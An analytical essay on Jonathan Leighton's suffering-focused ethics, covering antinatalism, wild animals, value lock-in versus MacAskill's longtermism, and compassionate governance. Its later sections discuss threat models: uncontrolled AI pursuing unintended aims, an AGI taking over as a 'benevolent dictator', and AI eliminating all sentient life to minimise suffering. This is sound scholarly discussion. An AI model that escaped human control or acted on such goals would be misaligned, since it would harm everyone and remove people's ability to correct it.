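Leighton could do better by relying on the empty view alone. If every moment of experience is separate, happiness at other moments, whether in the same life or someone else's, can't compensate for a moment of agony. This supports his refusal to offset suffering with happiness, and it doesn't depend on consent. He therefore can't treat the open and empty views as interchangeable, since the open view makes offsetting easier to defend. He would still need a separate reason to concentrate on extreme suffering, because happiness at other moments can't compensate for mild pain either.

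None of this would satisfy someone who thinks people themselves matter, not only their experiences. Leighton's best response is that he doesn't want anyone to live by the detached view alone.

### The tango

In *New book The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton describes two ways of being in the world. One is as an intuitive human being who wants to thrive and lead a meaningful life, and the other is as a detached, rational agent who wants to prevent unbearable suffering. He told Woodhouse that neither wins, which is why he compares them to partners in a tango. On personal identity, for example, he doesn't think a universally applicable ethics can ignore the truth about the self, but he also thinks people get much of the meaning in their lives from closed individualism.

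Woodhouse suggested rationality and intuition as two more partners, and he and Leighton then discussed the risks of taking rationality too far, using classical utilitarianism as the example.

It is at least realistic to expect both outlooks to persist. According to Qualia Computing's *God and Open Individualism*, anyone could be persuaded intellectually of any of the three views of identity without their own identity feeling any different. A change in that feeling would not always be pleasant. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gómez Emilsson mentions depersonalisation, a disorder in which people stop feeling like a person. His fellow guest David Pearce, who wants to use technology to abolish suffering, recommends something like a tango between views of time. He finds it depressing to think that the future already exists, and says it is often best to think of it as open.

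The tango metaphor is less helpful when the partners want different things. A father with $500 to spare could pay for his daughter's music lessons or give the money to a campaign for access to morphine. The detached agent in him would choose the campaign, and would do so again with the next $500, while the human being in him wants the lessons. To give weight to both, he needs some idea of how much each should get, which the metaphor doesn't provide.

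Leighton does put the detached agent's view ahead of the human wish for survival when considering whether the future is worth preserving. In the announcement, he writes that only a future that reflects the importance of preventing extreme suffering is "a reasonable one to try to preserve". He is more relaxed about everyday life, and one section of the book explains how obsessive utilitarianism can be self-defeating.

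### Antinatalism

The two outlooks conflict most sharply over antinatalism, the view that bringing beings into existence is wrong. Woodhouse asked whether a focus on suffering leads to antinatalism. He described the underlying idea as a belief that a universe without value would be better than one with enormous negative value.

Leighton called this "an entirely valid perspective". Suffering has gone on for hundreds of millions of years, he said, and someone who understood how bad it was wouldn't willingly have created this world from scratch. They would want to improve the design first. But people already live in the world, so he focuses on what they can reasonably do now. He wants them to confront suffering while respecting the intuitions they need to live. He sees no obligation to take destructive steps, and thinks humanity can continue to exist and flourish if it uses technology correctly.

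The philosopher David Benatar, a prominent antinatalist, also rejects coercion. The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism* quotes him as saying that antinatalists are not committed to "the 'fascism' part" and should oppose it. Benatar still thinks that having children is morally forbidden, while Leighton, who avoids "ought", does not forbid it.

His reply deals with the world's past and with people already alive. A couple deciding whether to have a child are in a different position, because the child doesn't exist yet. Roughly one in a thousand children born will develop cluster headaches. Because Leighton rejects offsetting, the other 999 lives can't make up for that person's attacks. To the detached agent, this counts against all thousand births, unless the children prevent more suffering than they endure.

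In Leighton's "tango" between reason and intuition, the couple's wish for a family falls on the side of intuition. He offers them no rule for weighing the two. This is consistent with an ethics that avoids telling people what they ought to do, but an antinatalist could fairly complain that he accepts the reasoning without drawing the conclusion.

### Becoming vegan

Leighton didn't particularly care about animals when he was growing up. He told Woodhouse that "you like dogs and cats" but don't think about the food on your plate. By 2011 he had written about animal suffering in *The Battle for Compassion*, but he wasn't yet vegan. He became a vegetarian after some effective altruists asked him about veganism, and went vegan not long after learning about dairy from a friend.

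Leighton asked himself why he hadn't changed his diet earlier. The conversation covered emotional and cultural attachments to certain foods, and how people reject an argument because accepting it would require a change they don't want to make. Leighton also thinks that society teaches people when to feel empathy, and that people are afraid of seeming weird. His own story fits OPIS's view that rational argument could in principle be enough to make people compassionate but usually isn't. He had already written the argument down, but he changed his diet only after other people raised the subject with him.

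### Helping wild animals

Some vegans object to animal farming mainly because it is a form of oppression. Leighton agrees with them but thinks a focus on suffering is broader. If exploitation were the only problem, people would have no reason to help a wild deer dying of an infection, because nobody is exploiting it. Leighton thinks the deer's suffering matters whatever its cause, and that only humans can do anything about it.

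Some environmentalists regard nature as sacred and think it should be left alone. Leighton asks them whether they would change places with a wild animal, or whether they are speaking from the privilege of having been born human in a relatively safe part of the world. The question is a good test of whether wild animals' suffering matters, but it doesn't show that people know how to reduce it.

The objection from human hubris is that people who intervene in nature may do more harm than good. Leighton answered that if an effective method existed, it would arguably be "extremely uncompassionate" not to use it. Someone worried about hubris can agree with this and still doubt that such a method exists, so the case for intervening depends on the particular methods. Leighton and Woodhouse discussed vaccination, contraception, wildlife corridors, habitat restoration, rescue from natural disasters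 and, much more speculatively, bioengineering.

Rescuing animals from a flood is the easiest intervention to defend, because it helps particular animals and changes little else. Vaccination is more complicated because in a stable population, each breeding pair has on average two offspring that survive to breed, however many are born. If food limits the population, some of the animals saved from disease will starve instead, so the vaccine reduces suffering only if the disease was a worse way to die than starvation. Contraception could help, because fewer animals would be born to compete for food.

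Corridors and restored habitats are probably the least controversial methods, but they fit Leighton's ethics worst because they may allow more animals to live, and more animals usually means more cases of extreme suffering. The announcement of his book lists a section on this conflict between preserving the environment and reducing wild animal suffering.

Leighton admitted that using bioengineering to reduce animals' ability to feel pain is "probably very controversial today". Pain warns animals of injury, so removing it entirely could leave them worse off, but his ethics doesn't require that. An animal that could feel pain at 4 out of 10 but never at 9 would still have a warning, without the suffering he most wants to prevent. Making that change across a whole species without harming other species around it would be far harder than vaccinating animals.

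According to Sentientism, Leighton said later in the conversation, while discussing politics, that nobody can control a complex system and that "all you can do is try to nudge things in the right direction". Ecosystems are complex systems too, so by that standard it would be sensible to start with a small trial that people can stop, such as vaccinating one species in one area and then checking how the surviving animals live and die.

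## Technology, AI and compassionate governance, 2022–2026

Leighton's main fear about AI is that it could make a cruel society permanent. He explained why in a long post in December 2022, a few weeks before *The Tango of Ethics* came out. The post was partly a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, a founding figure of effective altruism, who had just published *What We Owe the Future*. The book argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

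Leighton also cares about the far future, but he thought effective altruism had become so focused on human survival and AI safety that it neglected suffering. MacAskill's book opens by asking readers to imagine living through every human life in turn, with all its good and bad experiences. Leighton replied that many of those lives include torture, and that anyone who relived them would scream for the experiment to end.

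Leighton supports preventing human extinction, since the catastrophes that could cause it would also cause widespread suffering. But if humanity survives, its future could still be terrible. He thought that Russia, China or even the United States, if its politics went badly wrong, could use AI to entrench totalitarian rule, without the AI itself being in charge. Dictators have always needed police, soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. A government that used AI to do their work would have much less to fear from its own people.

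This would be value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the world and becomes very hard to change. As a defence, Leighton proposed starting to entrench compassionate values first.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

MacAskill thinks this would be a mistake. He argues that the values of any period contain serious errors, so a lock-in a century ago would have preserved many moral views that people now reject. He would prefer humanity to reflect for much longer, even many centuries. He also warns that anyone who tried to lock in values through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, might lose control of it altogether. He adds that if everyone knew lock-in was ruled out, nobody would need to race to achieve it first, neglecting precautions or using military force.

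Leighton doesn't believe the world can wait centuries for philosophers to agree on good values, because someone could impose bad ones long before then, and even a partial lock-in of those values could be hard to escape. If people might lose control of AI, he wants it to have good values before that happens, provided that is technically possible. He also asked how anyone could secure compassionate government without some kind of lock-in, and whether people wouldn't want that kind.

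Leighton quotes MacAskill's argument about racing but doesn't answer it directly. The argument applies to Leighton's plan, because a group that expects its rivals to entrench their values has a reason to move first, even if every group calls its values compassionate.

Leighton's case for acting early depends on whether trying to entrench better values removes more risk than it adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cruel regime has a 30% chance of taking permanent control if nobody makes the attempt. The attempt lowers this to 20%, but has a 5% chance of making a terrible moral mistake permanent. The total risk falls from 30% to 25%, so the attempt is worthwhile. If the chance of a terrible mistake is 15%, the total rises to 35% and waiting is better. Leighton therefore needs to show that a mistake is unlikely, as well as that waiting is dangerous.

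### Whether his values are safe to entrench

He argues that people already know the main principles:

- Intense suffering, and especially extreme suffering, is terrible, and people need to avoid it wherever possible, whoever experiences it.
- People have physical and emotional needs, and blissful experiences make their lives feel worthwhile.
- Harming some people for the sake of a greater total good offends strong moral intuitions.
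- Cooperation is usually the best way to ensure everyone's wellbeing.

Leighton thinks "we wouldn't risk much" by starting to entrench these four principles. Most people would probably accept all of them, but they can conflict. For example, an AI might have to decide whether a billion people should settle a new planet, where about a million of them will develop cluster headaches if medicine hasn't improved. The first principle counts against the settlement and the second counts in favour. Leighton, who rejects offsetting, would give the first more weight than a classical utilitarian would. The principles are widely acceptable only while they are unranked, but an AI that nobody could correct would need a ranking.

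Leighton admits there is no objectively correct, non-arbitrary way to make such decisions. This is tolerable in ordinary politics because a later government can decide differently, but a lock-in would make an arbitrary choice permanent.

Leighton and MacAskill come closest to agreeing on the Golden Rule. MacAskill suggests that longtermists should promote such general principles because they are likely to stay relevant. Leighton would extend the rule to all sentient beings and help those in the most urgent need first. Many people could accept the first change, but the second introduces the contested premise of his ethics, that urgency decides what matters.

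MacAskill also lists the moral status of animals and artificial beings as an unsettled question. Leighton found this puzzling, since to him any being that can suffer deserves moral concern. But that principle doesn't determine which beings can suffer. An AI with a fixed, false belief that fish feel nothing could follow Leighton's values perfectly and still allow enormous suffering. One reader asked whether a lock-in should also include a naturalistic way of forming beliefs. That would help if it let the AI revise its belief about fish when the evidence changed.

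A narrower lock-in would be easier to defend. A constitution can ban torture in a clause that can't be amended and leave almost everything else to later generations. Countries could likewise permanently forbid governments and AI systems from deliberately causing extreme suffering, and few moral views would oppose such a ban. But it would not oblige anyone to treat cluster headaches or help wild animals, so it falls well short of what Leighton wants. He makes a good case that waiting is dangerous, but doesn't show that it would be safe to make his fuller set of values permanent.

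### What an AI might learn from human conduct

Leighton also argued that even people who care mostly about the far future have a reason to relieve suffering now. If developers design an AGI to adopt human values and it learns them from what people do, how people treat humans and animals today could shape its values for a very long time. For instance, an AI that learned from shopping records might infer that cheap chicken matters more than chickens' pain. He also worried that a society preoccupied with the future might appear to give present suffering low priority. He did not call this the most likely scenario.

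How much human conduct matters depends on what the AI learns from. It would matter less if the AI learned mainly from the ideals people profess, which usually condemn cruelty. If conduct is what counts, the argument supports ending factory farming much more strongly than it supports the campaigns OPIS was known for, because giving morphine to a few thousand more patients would hardly change the overall record of human behaviour.

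Leighton also thinks that putting compassionate values into practice makes them normal, and that people who grow up with them are more likely to build them into future institutions. This version of the argument doesn't depend on how AI learns.

### Digital suffering

By the time he spoke to Woodhouse in 2024, Leighton had extended the argument to digital suffering, which artificial minds might experience if they can be sentient. According to Sentientism, he thought intervening to prevent it might in some ways be less controversial than helping wild animals, because it would not interfere with nature.

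Leighton's case is also stronger for artificial minds than for wild animals. Wild animals already exist, so helping them means changing an ecosystem, but artificial minds that could suffer may not exist yet, and people could decline to create them. On his view, nobody would be missing anything, as with the lifeless planet. The hard part is knowing which systems could suffer. A ban that was too broad would prohibit useful machines that feel nothing, and one that was too narrow would allow some that can suffer.

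Woodhouse worried that humans might create trillions of artificial beings able to suffer, and so unintentionally act as an evil creator. Leighton answered that once something becomes possible, there is "a pretty good chance of it being created somewhere" unless countries reach a global agreement. He didn't think the problem was simply technological, and said the strongest safeguard was worldwide compassionate governance, his term for government organised around meeting needs and preventing the suffering of all sentient beings.

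A simple calculation supports his view that agreement is needed. Suppose 200 governments and companies could create such minds, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If 190 of them join an agreement and keep to it, the chance falls to about 10%. But the ten that stay out may be the most determined. If each of them has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one creates such minds is about 89%, and the agreement achieves very little.

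### Woodhouse's question about bad actors

Woodhouse said that appeals to compassion can sound like asking everyone to be nice, and he asked how a compassionate ethics could survive against totalitarians, fascists, sociopaths and others who act in bad faith.

Leighton's answer was a mass movement. He said that most people don't want to be controlled by totalitarian governments or by large corporations that care only about shareholder value. He is probably right, but a movement depends on people being able to organise, and a totalitarian government with powerful AI would be well placed to stop them. So his answer works best as a way to prevent such governments from taking power.

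The two also discussed game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Leighton drew on Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who studies why competing groups end up in arms races that none of them wanted. Imagine two countries deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system, with these invented payoffs:

| | Country B holds back | Country B builds |
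|---|---|---|
| **Country A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Country A builds** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 1 instead of 3. A penalty of 3 for building would change this, because a country that built alone would then get 2, less than the 3 it gets by holding back. If both built, they would get −2 each.

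Leighton and Woodhouse considered transparency as a partial solution. It would help countries detect violations, but in this example holding back is the better choice only because of the penalty, and somebody has to be strong enough to impose it. Woodhouse made a similar point when he said that compassionate people might need more power than those who believe that might makes right, and might sometimes have to use force. Leighton's remark that "you can't just talk peace and love" suggests that he accepted at least part of this.

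In the 2022 post, Leighton had already warned that highly centralised power can easily become dystopian, although scattered power makes catastrophes more likely. If an AGI did take over, he wanted it to be like the most compassionate benevolent dictator, working to eradicate extreme suffering without threatening people or unduly limiting their freedom. He doubted whether it could truly be benevolent, and noted that Schmachtenberger calls the idea messianic.

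### From pain relief to government

Leighton had called for better decision-making in his 2015 film, but he began to make it OPIS's main work with the 2022 post. He described access to pain medicines as a relatively narrow cause and thought OPIS could achieve far more by changing the principles of government. He saw both kinds of work as ways of addressing people's needs.

In January 2023, Leighton was a guest on a podcast by Humanimal Trust, a charity that promotes cooperation between human and veterinary medicine. VetClick's *New ‘Humanimal Connection’ Podcast Shines A Light On The Links* dates the episode to 17 January and gives his subject as ethical governance in research. Buzzel (2023), in *Jane RVN hosts new human-animal bond podcast series*, covered the launch a week later. The episode description in Humanimal Trust's *The Humanimal Connection* mentions only the importance of ethical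 governance. The interview came a year before the Sentientism conversation and concerned the conduct of research rather than the government of countries.

OPIS spent that year planning a guide to compassionate governance. *World Governance Approaches to Suffering* (Partners for a Global Management of Suffering, 2024) quotes the concept note, in which OPIS proposed a manifesto, a report on suffering worldwide, and publicity stunts that included a puzzle with "Banksy-style intrigue". OPIS also said it would stabilise small improvements one at a time, so that it wouldn't have to get everything right at once. This is safer than entrenching a whole set of values, because people can check each improvement before making it permanent.

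Leighton told Woodhouse that governments should respond to the needs of every sentient being their actions affect. He thought that people who feel heard become more willing to listen and that this could lead to far greater cooperation between countries. He mentioned a webinar on Israel and Palestine that OPIS had just held. OPIS's *Promoting compassionate governance* describes the webinar's four speakers as peace-builders from both sides, including Maoz Inon, whose parents Hamas killed on 7 October 2023.

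The guide, *Compassionate Governance*, came out in June 2025, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. It covers ethics, game theory, conflict resolution, democratic reform and AI, and includes policy recommendations on human, animal and possibly machine suffering. In the AI section, OPIS argues that people should try to keep control of AI, drawing on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and on PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The launch webinar's panel included founders of PauseAI US, the vegan advocacy group ProVeg and the Israeli-Palestinian peace group Combatants for Peace.

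One of the guide's democratic reforms shows how its approach differs from a lock-in. OPIS wants countries to move away from first-past-the-post elections, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. Under that system, an animal welfare party with 5% support spread evenly across a country would probably win no seats. In a 200-seat parliament with fully proportional representation, it would win about ten. An extremist party with the same support would too, so the reform improves representation without guaranteeing compassion.

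OPIS also recommends citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents study an issue and propose what to do. It is working to have all suffering beings represented in these discussions, according to its home page. A speaker for farmed animals could tell members about the animals' suffering, but the members might still vote to keep factory farms. Leighton would then have to persuade them or wait for another assembly, which could change course. MacAskill wants to protect that freedom.

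OPIS now presents compassionate governance first on its home page but has continued its medical work. In May 2025, a month before the guide, it published a series of cluster headache cases, which the philosopher Peter Singer later cited in a newspaper column.

### Aligned with the wrong values

Leighton returned to AI twice in July 2026, once in an article for Thakur's *Techplomacy Magazine*, a monthly on technology and diplomacy with a focus on the Global South. The introduction in Thakur (2026), *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, presents the article as a case for making the prevention of suffering central to government, with examples including dying patients denied morphine and autonomous weapons "with no off switch". It also raises the problem of how to talk about compassion in a security briefing without being laughed at.

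Four days later, in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and David Veldran (2026) announced a paper on how AI could cause large-scale suffering. They describe three kinds of risk: people misusing AI, an uncontrolled AI with aims its makers never intended, and an uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. They think others have largely overlooked the last. Giving AI society's present values, they write, "would not amount to genuine moral alignment".

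Such an AI might expand factory farming because people had always wanted cheap meat. It might also pursue a measure of wellbeing that leaves out the worst suffering. For instance, an AI that tried to help the people least satisfied with life could overlook many of the cluster headache patients in OPIS's survey.

The paper has much in common with MacAskill's position. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill was still warning that locking in today's best guesses could preserve errors nobody can see yet. Leighton and Veldran agree that present values contain such errors. This makes Leighton's 2022 proposal harder to defend, because if whole societies have moral blind spots, a small group of reformers may have them too. It doesn't contradict the proposal, since Leighton wanted to entrench better values than society's.

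Leighton and Veldran recommend responsible human control over AI, international cooperation based on compassionate values, and assessments of how AI systems affect suffering. Human control would make mistakes easier to correct, but it wouldn't prevent cruelty. They say that people could misuse fully controlled AI, for example to make factory farming more efficient, and might also create suffering inside AI systems as a by-product of other goals. An uncontrolled AI might also create such suffering as a by-product, or create suffering minds as a strategy in a conflict.

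They also count the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life as a risk from misaligned AI. An AI whose only goal was to minimise suffering might do this, so Leighton can call it a failure of alignment only if the plus sign in xNU+ gives independent weight to the wish to go on living.
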